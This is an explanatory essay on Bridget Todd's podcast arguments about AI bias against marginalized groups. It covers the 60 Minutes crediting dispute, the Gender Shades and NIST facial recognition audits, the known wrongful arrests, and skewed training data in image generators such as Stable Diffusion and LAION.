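# Bridget Todd on algorithmic bias and AI harms to marginalized communities

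## Bridget Todd's podcasts and her argument about biased AI

Bridget Todd is an American podcaster and writer who covers how technology treats women, Black people and other marginalized groups. She created and hosts *There Are No Girls on the Internet*, which began in July 2020, and since 2022 she has also hosted *IRL: Online Life Is Real Life*, a podcast from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Much of her work concerns AI, especially systems that fail or harm Black women. She interviews people who run experiments on these systems and people the systems have hurt, and she argues that the public hears too little from either group.

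The central problem is algorithmic bias, which means systematic differences in how a computer system treats or misjudges groups of people. Facial recognition software, which compares a face with stored faces to confirm or find an identity, is biased if it confuses two Black women more often than two white men. One common cause is the training data, the examples from which an AI system learns patterns. Amazon, for instance, built a recruitment tool on past applications that came mostly from men, and the tool then counted the word "women's" against an applicant, as Stewart recounts in *We Won't Let Women of Color Get Left Behind in Tech*. The word was a proxy, a recorded trait that stands in for another, so the software could penalize women without a field for sex. Outsiders usually find such faults through an audit, a structured test of a system or dataset that compares results across groups.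 The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, audits facial recognition by running companies' software on photographs and comparing the errors by race and sex.

### The shows

Todd taught writing and social change at Howard University before she got her first podcasting job in 2011, as a producer on an activism show called *The Flaming Sword of Justice*. In *Why TANGOTI?* (2020), a conversation with her producer Michael Amato, she said her own show grew partly out of an ignored warning. Shafiqah Hudson had noticed people impersonating Black women on social media and tried to warn others. A Senate inquiry later confirmed that Russian operatives had used the same tactics around the 2016 election, and Todd wondered whether the election might have gone differently had anyone listened to Hudson. Her work on AI describes the same pattern, in which a Black woman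 gives an early warning and official confirmation comes years later.

Todd made the early seasons while working for UltraViolet, a gender-justice advocacy group. As its communications director, she met with leaders of Reddit, Twitter, Facebook and TikTok to press for safer policies, according to the biography attached to her *AI Is Shaping the Future of the Web*. She is a campaigner as well as a journalist, and her advocacy is evident in her work. More recently, she has become a fellow at the MacArthur Foundation and an affiliate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. She and Amato released an audiobook, *Love at First Prompt*, in July 2026, as Cole (2026) notes in *The Tragedy and Ecstasy of AI Companions (with Bridget Todd)*.

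*There Are No Girls on the Internet* mixes several formats, which are reliable for different things. In the long interviews, a researcher or an affected person speaks first-hand, and Todd mostly draws them out. *Disinformed*, a 2021 mini-series, includes similar interviews as well as commentaries in which Todd discusses a news story alone for a few minutes. In the weekly news roundups, Todd and sometimes a guest co-host react to other outlets' reporting, so their factual claims are only as reliable as the articles behind them. For example, the notes for one 2026 episode, on Audible's *Mia Ballard's novel Shy Girl was cancelled for using AI* page, link to *Variety* for the news that OpenAI was closing its video app Sora.

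IRL is a more institutional product. Mozilla launched it in 2017 with other hosts and brought Todd in for Season 6, in 2022, which was an audio edition of its annual Internet Health Report. Season 7 was about how to build AI that puts people ahead of profit. Mozilla's *About IRL* credits its Insights team with leading the editorial direction and an outside company, Pacific Content, with leading production. The Mozilla Foundation worked with the public media organization PRX on Season 8, a four-part series that began on June 17, 2025. Todd described its subject as AI that already shapes daily life, from insurers' healthcare decisions to policing. Todd hosts IRL, but Mozilla at least partly chooses the topics and guests, and it has its own cause to promote, since it says its mission includes making AI more trustworthy.

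### The argument

Todd makes most of her argument in a few minutes of *CBS erases Black women in a story about racial bias* (2021), one of the *Disinformed* commentaries. She says the industry treats Black women "like outsiders in tech spaces," which leaves the design of important systems to "teams of homogenous people with biases they might not even realize." Their products then harm people. Her example is facial recognition, which has led police to arrest Black people for crimes they had nothing to do with. She also argues that people from the groups at risk are often the ones who find the fault, and credits what the public knows about bias in facial recognition to research by three Black women, Joy Buolamwini, Timnit Gebru and Deb Raji.

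The exclusion is older than AI. In her first episode, *How women built the Internet* (2020), Todd said that early computing was so commonly women's work that people measured computing power in "kilo-girls." Her guest, the tech historian Claire Evans, dated the change to between the late 1960s and the 1980s and attributed it more to money than to men. Once the industry became lucrative, she said, the first generation of women programmers aged out and there were few openings for younger women. Todd concluded that pushing women out has consequences "not just for women, but for everybody." Evans thought the clearest remedy was to diversify the companies fast, though she doubted that this alone would overcome the commercial pressures.

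Todd's argument combines three claims, about who builds an AI system, whom it harms and who gets credit for discovering the harm. Each could be true without the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The usual evidence for the claim about builders is a headcount. Fortune's *The Black women making tech more equal* (2021) cites a 2020 San Jose State University study which found that Black people made up 3% of employees at the top 75 tech companies. That figure does not establish that the makeup of a team causes the bias. Establishing that would take a comparison of products from different teams, or a particular fault traced to a check the team never thought to run. Amazon's recruitment tool fits Todd's claim poorly because its skew came from the historical applications. A team of women training on the same records could have ended up with much the same tool, and engineers on the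 project caught the problem. Her claim is more plausible if it is about noticing bias, because a team is less likely to test for a failure that none of its members has suffered.

Harm is easier to measure. An audit can show that error rates differ between groups, and arrest records or users' testimony can show how the errors affected particular people, whoever wrote the software. Claims about credit need another kind of evidence, which is a record of who did the work and whom others cited, named or put on air. In her commentary on CBS, Todd discusses a case where much of that record is public.

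### The *60 Minutes* dispute

On May 16, 2021, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast a segment on police use of facial recognition. The correspondent, Anderson Cooper, interviewed Robert Williams and Nijeer Parks, two Black men who said police had wrongfully arrested them after a facial recognition search. He also spoke to Williams's wife, Melissa, and to Detroit's police chief, James Craig. The outside experts were Clare Garvie, a lawyer at Georgetown's Center on Privacy and Technology, and Patrick Grother, the computer scientist who led NIST's testing. Nobody in the transcript, CBS News' *Facial Recognition* (2021), mentions Buolamwini, Gebru or Raji. Cooper calls a study by Grother's team a "landmark" and asks him why race or gender would lead to a misidentification. Grother replies that developers build an algorithm from a finite number of photos, which may not be demographically balanced.

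Buolamwini, an MIT researcher who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to raise awareness of AI's harms, had expected to appear in the *60 Minutes* episode. She told The Lily, for *'60 Minutes' ran an episode about algorithm bias*, that she had spent eight to ten hours with the producers over a few months, recommending research and building a demonstration for the programme of how the software analyzes a face. CBS scheduled an on-camera interview with her, but cancelled it while she was on her way to take a COVID-19 test for the show. She then helped create a petition, OrganizeFor's *Black Women Did The Work. Then They Were Denied The Credit* (2021), which adds that she had urged the producers to cover Williams's arrest and recommended that they talk to Grother.

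Todd's episode came out on May 21. She granted that Grother knows his subject and pointed out that he cites the women's work himself. The petition confirms that NIST's study cites Buolamwini's master's thesis, and a paper she wrote with Raji, as "motivation." Todd also said that Grother acknowledges theirs as *the* landmark study, a claim that is not in the petition. She asked why a segment on racial bias would "only talk to white researchers." The episode's strongest language, about erasure being "routine" and "systemic," comes from the petition, which Todd read aloud before telling listeners where to sign it.

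The petition demanded that CBS publicly apologize for the erasure and for poor communication during production, adopt a policy of formally crediting every willing source, and air a segment by the end of 2021 on the Black women leading this research. It had roughly 6,000 signatures by the time The Lily covered it. Garvie, one of the two experts CBS put on air, agreed with the critics. "We're missing a crucial part of the story," she wrote in a tweet quoted in Goforth's *'60 Minutes' ran a segment on racial bias in facial recognition*.

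CBS replied two days after the broadcast and three days before Todd's episode, which does not mention the reply. CBS News' *An editor's note on our report, "Facial Recognition"* (2021) calls Buolamwini "an important part of the research we did" and contains no apology. It explains that the producers had narrowed the story to current police practice, the lack of national guidelines and the two arrests, which took up all the available time. It also says that the producers were last in touch with Buolamwini in February, which would put the cancellation about three months before the broadcast. Todd says CBS cancelled "at the very last minute", which could easily lead listeners to think it happened closer to the broadcast.

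CBS's explanation accounts for dropping an interview, but it does not account very well for the missing names. The finished segment still covered racial bias and a study that grew partly out of Buolamwini's research, and one sentence of narration could have acknowledged that connection. Todd therefore has the stronger argument about credit. The petition's charge that CBS left the women out deliberately is unproven, because neither side has published anything that shows what the producers intended.

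### Credit, expertise and Sydette Harry

Although the finding reached the audience, Todd thinks it matters whose name went with it, because credit settles who counts as an authority. "We aren't seen as experts, even in the fields that we build," she said of Black women in tech. On *60 Minutes*, Cooper introduced Garvie as someone whose input legislators, police and software developers had all sought, which gives some idea of what that status brings. Recognition also matters when a company fights back, because a critic whom the public already regards as the authority on a subject is harder to dismiss. After a 2019 paper showed that commercial facial analysis tools failed on women with dark skin, executives at Amazon's cloud division tried to discredit Buolamwini and her co-authors, Johnson reports in *Black women, AI, and overcoming historical patterns of abuse*.

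The Lily describes research on citations co-led by the anthropologist Christen Smith, who started the Cite Black Women movement after she saw her own work paraphrased without credit at a conference. In top anthropology journals, Black women made up 46 of 5,445 cited scholars, or about 0.8%, which is about a third of their 2.6% share of American anthropologists. Universities use citations to decide promotion and tenure, so the gap can affect careers. However, this is a raw comparison from one discipline, and showing the same gap in AI research would require a similar count there.

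Two months before the CBS episode, Todd had discussed the question at more length with Sydette Harry, a writer and archivist who had worked in an Apple store and later led user research for the Coral Project, which built comment systems for newspapers. Harry had just published an essay in *Wired* on the industry's failure to listen to Black women. In *The Future of the Internet with Sydette Harry* (2021), she said that the internet has an enormous cast, but its makers still assume that the "point of view character" is a white man between 25 and 60 of a certain class, and everybody else gets that role for one viral moment. Her example was Clubhouse, a then-popular audio app that did not work on Android phones and had no captions, which made it nearly unusable for deaf people.

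Harry was just as critical of journalists. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, she noticed that the experts on television were white and came "from the same four schools," although Black women had been describing online harassment for years. She said that editors who find one Black woman difficult treat that as a reason to stop looking, when they could call another. Todd added that things might have gone differently if someone with power had listened. Harry also said that "I told you so" is sometimes "a cry for help," because the speaker really wants to know what it would have taken for people to act.

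Most of this concerns social media and the press, with little about AI, but it sharpens one of Todd's ideas. Todd likes to say that marginalized people are the experts of their own experiences. Harry uses the word "expert" more selectively. She does not want to be the lone expert on anything outside her field, and when Todd asked about groups that the internet excludes, including sex workers, she said she was not the person to ask. If a job needs a lot of math, she would tell people to hire someone else. Applied to AI, this suggests a division of labor: people who live with a system can report that it fails them, often before anyone else knows, but someone still has to measure how often it fails and for whom. Buolamwini is so useful to Todd's case partly because she could do both.

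### A critic who likes technology

Todd does not oppose technology or AI. In her introduction to a reading list for IRL's 2022 season, she wrote that she grew up with her father's Funkadelic and Prince records and heard in them a connection between Black people, technology and the future. She calls Prince "the OG tech critic" because he used new tools inventively and backed projects to bring them to underrepresented communities, while being blunt about the harm they could do. She describes critics of the big tech companies as "tech alchemists" who look at how things are and ask why they can't be better. She also complained that constant talk of harm leaves less room for conversations about possibility.

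Her choice of episodes supports this. She has made one on Missy Elliott as a digital innovator and another, *What the History of Autotune Tells Us About the Future of AI*, on a tool that prominent musicians once said was ruining music but that is now an accepted part of making it. IRL's episode on AI in the creative industries, which Talk Python lists, features a comedy writer who helped draft the Hollywood writers' proposals for managing AI, and Holly Herndon, a musician and computer scientist who developed deepfake tools so that other people could make music with her voice. Herndon also licenses the use of her voice. Todd finds that kind of control missing when a company releases a system that nobody tested on people like her.

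## Tests of facial recognition and the wrongful arrests

In her May 2021 commentary on *60 Minutes*, Todd said that facial recognition is "unreliable when it comes to people with darker skin tones and women's faces." She said the wrongful arrests she mentioned were "based solely on" faulty software, though she named nobody. The best-known experiments by the researchers she credited tested a related kind of software. More direct evidence comes from NIST, which found that most facial recognition programs mistake women and Black people for someone else more often, although a few showed no detectable difference.

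### Gender Shades and the retest

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested gender classification software, which guesses from a photo whether a face is a man's or a woman's. The photo sets that researchers normally used for such tests consisted mostly of light-skinned people. They made up 79.6% of even a set that NIST had designed to be geographically diverse. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist gave each person a skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the rest as "darker."

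In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the percentage of each group whose sex the software misidentified.

| Company | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
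| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A customer who saw only IBM's overall error rate, 12.1%, would not have known that the product failed on about a third of darker-skinned women. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained some of the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the photos were consistent and the parliament included people of many skin types. All of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru did not conclude that skin color itself caused the errors, because it may correlate with face shapes or styles of presentation that were rare in the training data.

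Buolamwini and Raji (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had seen the results and released new versions. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft and from about 34 to 3.6 at Face++, but IBM's was still 16.7. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, compared with 16.97% in the retest, because it counted only answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence.

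The retest added Amazon, which was promoting facial recognition to police, and a smaller company, Kairos. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of the darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, while neither misclassified any of the lighter-skinned men. The contrast with the companies in the first study suggests that naming companies publicly gets them to fix their products, although nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving as well.

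### Facial recognition is a different task

A gender classifier labels a single photo as male or female. Facial recognition turns each face into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. If the score is above a threshold the operator chose, the system reports a match. A phone makes one such comparison, to check that the person holding it is the owner. Police usually compare a photo of a stranger with every face in a database. A company could be bad at gender classification and good at facial recognition, or the other way round.

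Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, complained that people widely cited the gender classification results as evidence against facial recognition, though those experiments had not tested it. Their NIST study was the first to report differences between demographic groups in database searches. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people, taken from US government files of mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

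The largest differences were in false matches, where the software wrongly identifies two people as the same person. Rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. In the good-quality application photos, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. In American mugshots, Native Americans had the highest rate, and Black and Asian people also had elevated rates. Most algorithms produced two to five times as many false matches for women as for men.

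Software can also fail to recognize someone who is in the database. The rates of these missed matches usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, and in the mugshots they were lowest for Black faces. Todd's word "unreliable" therefore fits false matches, which put innocent people under suspicion, much better than missed ones.

The NIST results are also relevant to her claim about who builds these systems. Some algorithms from China had low false match rates on East Asian faces, the reverse of the usual pattern. Grother and colleagues did not investigate causes, but they treat a developer's location as a rough guide to the faces in its training data. The difference may therefore come from the data rather than the team, as with Amazon's recruitment tool.

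Todd exaggerated when she said that the public knows about such bias "at all" only because of Black women researchers. Buolamwini and Gebru themselves cite a 2012 study by Klare and colleagues, which found that the systems US police used were less accurate for women, Black people and 18- to 30-year-olds.

### How far the gaps have closed

NIST still runs these tests and publishes the results on a leaderboard. Its December 2025 slides, *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, describe searches of a database of about 350,000 people born in four regions of the world. The false alarm rate is how often a search for someone who is not in the database produces a match anyway. In one example, an algorithm's false alarm rate for every group is at most three times its rate for Eastern European women. In other examples, the rate for West African women is about 19 times the rate for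 Eastern European women, and the rate for East Asian women is about 200 times as high.

Those multiples partly depend on how many people from each group are in the database, because more faces mean more chances of a false match. After adjusting for this, NIST gives two examples in which the rate for West African women is about 4 times and about 60 times the rate for European women.

The gaps have narrowed at some companies, but others still sell or submit software with very large ones. NIST says some developers have addressed the problem since 2019, but that leading algorithms, while very accurate, still generally make more false matches for African and Asian faces and for women. The 2019 study had already found no detectable difference between groups for several search algorithms, including one from the French company Idemia. A single percentage for the industry's progress would mean little,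 because the two tests used different photos and groups, and a police department normally uses only one algorithm.

Better cameras would not solve this. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false matches are more common in some groups than in others even when the photos are excellent. It adds that unbalanced training data, the explanation Grother gave on *60 Minutes*, can cause this difference. Poor lighting mostly causes the other error, failing to recognize the right person.

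### Why small error rates matter in a large database

A very low false match rate can still produce many wrong names, because a search compares one face with thousands. NIST gives the example of a hypothetical database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. In the example, the software wrongly matches two different women once in 100,000 comparisons and two different men once in 10 million, and it never matches a woman to a man.

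If police search for a woman who is not in the database, the software compares her with 20,000 other women, so the expected number of false matches is 20,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.2. For a man who is not in the database, it is 80,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.008. In 1,000 such searches for women and 1,000 for men, the software will produce about 200 false matches for women and 8 for men, even though women make up only a fifth of the database.

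Some searches produce more than one false match, so the chance that a search for a woman produces at least one is slightly lower, about 18%. With 200,000 women in the database and the same error rate, that chance would be about 86%.

Real differences can be just as large. At one fixed threshold, an algorithm in NIST's slides wrongly matched Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000 comparisons and Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72. An operator can raise the threshold to reduce false matches, but the software will then miss more people who are in the database.

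Many police searches, however, have no threshold. NIST explains that investigators have historically set the software to return a fixed number of the most similar faces, however weak the resemblance. If the culprit is not in the database, everyone on that list is innocent, whatever their race. Grother and colleagues call differences in the algorithm's false match rates "immaterial" in such searches. The outcome then depends on how well a person judges the candidates. They cite evidence that people often do this poorly and that the race and sex of both the reviewer and the face can affect the result.

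This weakens the connection Todd draws between the experiments and the arrests. If a department uses a threshold, the algorithm could easily give it more false matches for Black women. A department that always asks for the 50 closest faces will get 50 names for anybody, so its mistakes depend more on its officers.

### The known wrongful arrests

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has represented several of the people involved, tracks the known US cases. Yu and Wessler, who work on technology and privacy there, list 14 people whom police wrongfully arrested between February 2019 and August 2025 after a false match. They note that most of the known cases involve Black people. Three of the 14, all men, were arrested before Todd's commentary.

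Their list leaves out Alain Vizcay Osorio, who brings the count to at least 15. His 2024 arrest for check fraud led to a lawsuit against a detective in Florence, Kentucky. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let the suit proceed, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI."

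Porcha Woodruff, a Black woman, was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her in February 2023. Yu and Wessler list her pregnancy among the visible differences between the people police arrested and the suspects in the photos. The software picked out the wrong woman, but officers could have caught the mistake by comparing the suspect with the heavily pregnant person in front of them. Detroit police had reason to be careful because they had already arrested Michael Oliver and Robert Williams after false matches, and Williams had sued. Under the settlement of his case, officers can no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo lineup.

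Kimberlee Williams was arrested in June 2021, but her case came to light much more recently. She is a white grandmother from Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland. In December 2019 and January 2020, somebody impersonated customers at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent a security camera image to a national email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through facial recognition and replied with Williams's name and photo.

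The investigator told police in the first county that the name came from facial recognition, but did not say who had run the search or how. Police in the other two counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first case, which made a possible match from software look like an identification by a person.

Detectives compared the photos and thought the two women looked alike. They did not check whether Williams could have been in Maryland, although her social media posts carried location tags from Oklahoma. They also did not follow up a name on one of the fraudulent checks, or tell the court about the facial recognition when they applied for a warrant. Williams spent six months in jail and lost her job. This account comes from the ACLU, which represents her, but the main failures would be easy to confirm from the warrant applications and her posts.

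The software wrongly returned an innocent lookalike, which will happen regularly in large searches. She spent six months in jail because of what people did with that result. Her case also does not establish that the software was biased, since nobody has identified the program or its settings.

Angela Lipps's case is similar to hers. US Marshals arrested Lipps, who was 50, at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was babysitting four young children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). The warrant came from Fargo, North Dakota, and she is suing the city and a detective for $10 million. Yu and Wessler say that police there, too, apparently never investigated whether she could have been where the crime took place.

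Todd's phrase "based solely on" is not quite right for many of these arrests, because a witness or an officer usually agreed with the software. But their agreement added very little independent evidence. In at least seven cases, police put the person the software had picked into a photo lineup. The software had picked that person for resembling the suspect, and the people in the other photos resembled the suspect less, so a witness would naturally choose the same person.

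Sometimes better evidence was available. Police arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else. Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in April 2025, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man they wanted.

Nobody can calculate an error rate from these 15 cases without knowing how many searches police ran, how many led to an arrest, and how many of those arrests were wrong. The ACLU can count only the wrongful arrests that became public, and a defendant may never find out that police used the software, especially if they keep it from the court. The real number of wrongful arrests is probably higher, but there is no good way to estimate by how much.

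Black people make up most of the known cases, which could be because the software misidentifies them more often, because police search for Black suspects more often, or both. Separating those explanations would require knowing the race of everyone police searched for, including in searches that did not lead to a wrongful arrest. It is also unclear whether wrongful arrests are becoming more common. The ACLU's list includes between one and three made in each year from 2019 to 2025, though some recent ones may not be public yet.

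### Would accurate software solve the problem?

The industry has long disputed the picture Todd gives. In a response to the 2019 NIST study, SIA (2020), the trade group for security companies, said the software performed "far more effectively across racial and other demographic groups" than widely reported. Idemia, whose earlier algorithm had shown no detectable gap in false matches, is still among the leaders. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in NIST's latest search test. Todd's general statement does not describe such software very well, and a police department that bought it could avoid much of the disparity NIST found in other algorithms.

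The 2019 study used no images from surveillance video, which is where police often get a suspect's photo. NIST acknowledges that poor photos may widen or narrow the gaps in false matches, depending on the algorithm, and that researchers have not fully measured the effect. A police department would need to test its own system on its own kind of photos to learn how large its gaps are.

Equal error rates would not produce equal harm. In NIST's formula, the number of false matches depends on who gets searched, how often the software confuses people, and who is in the database. Improving the software changes only the error rate. Suppose the software is equally accurate for two groups of the same size, but police search for members of one group twice as often and store twice as many of their faces. If false matches occur only within a group, that group will get four times as many false matches.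 Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation across 100 police departments, by Clare Garvie and colleagues, which found that Black Americans were more likely to be subject to facial recognition searches.

Two of Todd's guests on "The Tech We Won't Build," a July episode of Mozilla's *IRL* (2022), objected to surveillance for reasons unrelated to errors. Yeshimabeit Milner described how her organization, Data for Black Lives, is resisting AI tools that police and others use to surveil and criminalize Black and Brown communities. Yves Moreau, an engineering professor in Belgium, explained why he wants academic journals to retract papers that use facial recognition and DNA profiling on minority groups.

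If a system is meant to track a minority, making it more accurate makes it better at tracking them. Improving accuracy can also intrude on people. After *Gender Shades*, IBM assembled a more diverse set of faces from Flickr photos, and the people in them had no chance to consent to that use.

Milner and Moreau's objection is stronger than the one about error rates in that improving the software cannot resolve it, but it is also harder to prove with a benchmark. Someone who supports police use could reply that a correct match may catch a violent criminal, and NIST counts a failure to identify a guilty person as a harm to society. The dispute is then about which searches police should be allowed to run and who checks them. US lawmakers have reached different answers. More than 20 cities and other jurisdictions ban police from using facial recognition, while Indiana allows it but, like Detroit,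 limits when officers can rely on a match to seek an arrest warrant.

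## Image generators and fake Black women online

In December 2022, Todd discussed Lensa, a phone app whose stylized portraits had filled her Facebook feed. The app was built around an image generator, an AI system that makes new pictures or video from text or uploaded photos. Todd's guest on *What is with those AI images all over Facebook right now?* (2022) was Azariah Cole-Shephard, a recent electrical engineering graduate who had written a popular Twitter thread telling people to delete the app.

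Todd had nearly bought the portraits herself. She was looking for the 10 to 20 photos Lensa needed and stopped only when it asked for her credit card. She was embarrassed by how quickly she had gone from thinking the trend was stupid to wanting to try it. She thinks tech companies are very good at exploiting that feeling.

Todd had noticed that Lensa's portraits lightened people's skin, slimmed their noses and sexualized women. Cole-Shephard added that the app changed Black people's hair texture, and that people who uploaded ordinary headshots got back bare-chested pictures of themselves. Todd also mentioned the writer Olivia Snow, who had reported in *Wired* that such an app made a sexualized image of her as a child. Cole-Shephard said Lensa's terms warned users against uploading pictures of children for this reason, and asked why the company was concerned only about minors.

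She also worried that users could harm other people, because nothing in the app stopped someone from uploading an ex-partner's photo, getting a nude and using it for blackmail. The user would have intended to make that picture, so bias in the software would not be the cause.

If one woman uploads a headshot and gets a nude back, that proves the app can do this, and she is the best authority on whether she agreed to it. But her account can't show how often it happens, or whether it happens more to Black women than to white women. People with upsetting portraits also had more reason to post about them than people who liked theirs. To measure the difference, researchers need to use the same instructions for portraits of people from different groups.

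*Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) describes a test of this kind on newer photo editors. The editors lightened the skin in 72% to 75% of edits to Black and Indian people's portraits, compared with 54% for East Asian people and 44% for white people. They also changed the apparent race of 14% of the Indian people and 1% of the white people. The test did not include Lensa, but it makes the complaints about Lensa much more believable. It also shows that these editors often lighten white people too, which Black users' complaints could not show.

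### Does an algorithm hold its programmer's bias?

Cole-Shephard explained this by saying that "algorithms hold the bias of the programmer." If an app sexualizes women, she said, the person training it was most likely looking for sexualized images. She also said that a model trained only on pictures of white women will make any other face look more like theirs. That bias would come from the skewed set of pictures, whatever the programmer's motives.

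The second explanation fits the way image generators learn. Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator that anyone can download, learned from datasets released by an open-source group called LAION, according to *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023). *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) describes how LAION made an early dataset, LAION-400M. LAION took images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, along with each image's alt text, a description meant mainly for blind users. It used a model called CLIP to score how well each description fitted its image, and discarded the pairs that scored below 0.3. That left about 414 million pairs, too many for anyone to look through.

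In training, a program adds random noise to an image, and the model predicts the noise from the noisy image and its caption. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. After a huge number of these corrections, the model can start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until it has a picture that matches the user's prompt. A portrait app also uses the customer's photos to guide the result.

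An image generator can favor light skin without anyone having preferred it. If most of the photos captioned "beautiful woman" show light-skinned women, then predicting light skin reduces the model's average error, and customers who request a beautiful portrait of themselves will tend to be shown with lighter skin. If pornographic sites caption their pictures "Latina," the model will associate the word with sex, whatever the user meant by it.

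Filters can add their own skew to training data. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) audits a program that scores how attractive LAION's images are so that developers can train on the better-looking ones. The program makes images of women more likely to enter the training data, even if its developers wanted only good-looking pictures. According to the audit, this could worsen the harm that image generators do to women.

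Todd made a related mistake about signatures. Some Lensa portraits had what looked like an artist's signature in the corner, and she concluded that the app had taken one artist's image and changed it slightly. But a model trained on many signed paintings can learn to add a scrawl in the corner, so the scrawl is evidence of signed art in the training data, not necessarily of copying. Generators do sometimes copy, because models can memorize images that recur in their training data. Birhane and colleagues noted in a 2023 paper that nearly 30% of a later LAION dataset consisted of duplicates.

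Cole-Shephard's slogan is therefore wrong if it means that biased output proves the programmer was biased. People still chose to scrape the web instead of selecting pictures, and to sell portraits that treated customers differently. Todd's claim about uniform teams is most plausible at the selling stage, when someone could have noticed the difference. Cole-Shephard said a professor had dismissed such problems, telling her that implicit bias did not exist, and later announced that he would publish his own study using her results.

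### Birhane's audits of the training data

Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who advises Mozilla, was a guest on the first episode of *IRL*'s seventh season, in October 2023. According to Mozilla's summary, she called for openness so that independent researchers can audit large datasets taken from the internet. She could audit LAION's data because LAION had published it. OpenAI and Google did not publish the datasets behind their early image generators, so outside researchers could not audit them.

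Birhane and colleagues began their 2021 audit with a search page for LAION-400M. Ordinary queries such as "Asian," "Aunty" and "Black-woman" returned images that clearly came from pornographic websites. They also checked the captions directly, in case the search software had caused these results. Of the 37,769 captions that contained "Latina," 28.2% had a word from a short list of sexual terms, either in the caption itself or in the web address. Of the 34,516 that contained "Desi," which refers to people of South Asian origin, 34.1% did.

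Those percentages are less reliable than the search results. The word list included "hot," which a filter that looks for strings of letters could also match in "photo" and "hotel." LAION's own software rated 79% of the flagged "Desi" images as unlikely to be explicit, even though LAION had set it to err on the side of flagging too much. Birhane and colleagues concluded that the software was unreliable, but the result could also mean that their word list caught many innocent pictures. They also gave no figure for white women. The audit shows that the dataset linked ordinary words for women of color to pornography, but not how much more often it did so than for other women.

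The 2023 audit tested whether a bigger dataset dilutes the problem, as some developers had assumed. The researchers sampled 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, which has about two billion pairs. Hate-speech detection software flagged 0.298% of the captions from the smaller dataset as hateful and 0.344% of those from the larger one, a relative increase of about 15%, or 12% on the paper's most cautious estimate. Birhane and colleagues suggest that LAION may have drawn on worse parts of the web as it grew, and note that it had also loosened the CLIP threshold from 0.3 to 0.28.

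About three hateful captions in a thousand would not explain why an app lightens skin. The result matters more as evidence against the idea that making a dataset larger makes it cleaner. It also covers only the captions, so it doesn't count a degrading picture with a harmless caption.

*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), another of Birhane's studies, tested models trained on these datasets. These models label pictures rather than generate them. For each photo of a face, they divided a total score of 1 among eight labels, including "human being" and "criminal." The average "criminal" score for Black men was 0.22 with the smaller dataset and 0.65 with the larger one. This is the most direct evidence in her audits that a bigger scraped dataset can make a model more racist, though an image generator might not respond the same way.

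### What newer generators produce

In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) tested whether the pictures have improved. They prompted four generations of Stable Diffusion for pictures of people in 20 occupations, using five neutral phrasings such as "a photo of a surgeon," and collected 2,000 images from each generation. The last column of the table gives the average gap between women's share of the pictures and their share of the same jobs in the United States.

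| Stable Diffusion version | Men | White people | Shortfall of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.0% | 56.7% | 27.1 points |
| 2.1 | 77.3% | 57.1% | 27.6 points |
| XL | 81.0% | 60.7% | 31.2 points |
| 3 Medium | 70.1% | 62.0% | 20.4 points |

Gender representation got worse in the previous version but improved in the newest one, which drew mostly women for seven of the ten jobs that women have historically done, up from two to four in earlier versions. But 98% of the pilots it drew were men, a higher share than before, and the share of white people rose with every version.

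The figures on race are less certain. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, a program that guesses gender and race from a face. *Gender Shades* found this kind of software unreliable for darker-skinned women. Gupta and Brown checked the program's gender guesses by hand on 50 images and agreed with 48, but reported no similar check for race. They also did not compare the racial mix with that of the workforce, so it is unclear whether 62% is too high.

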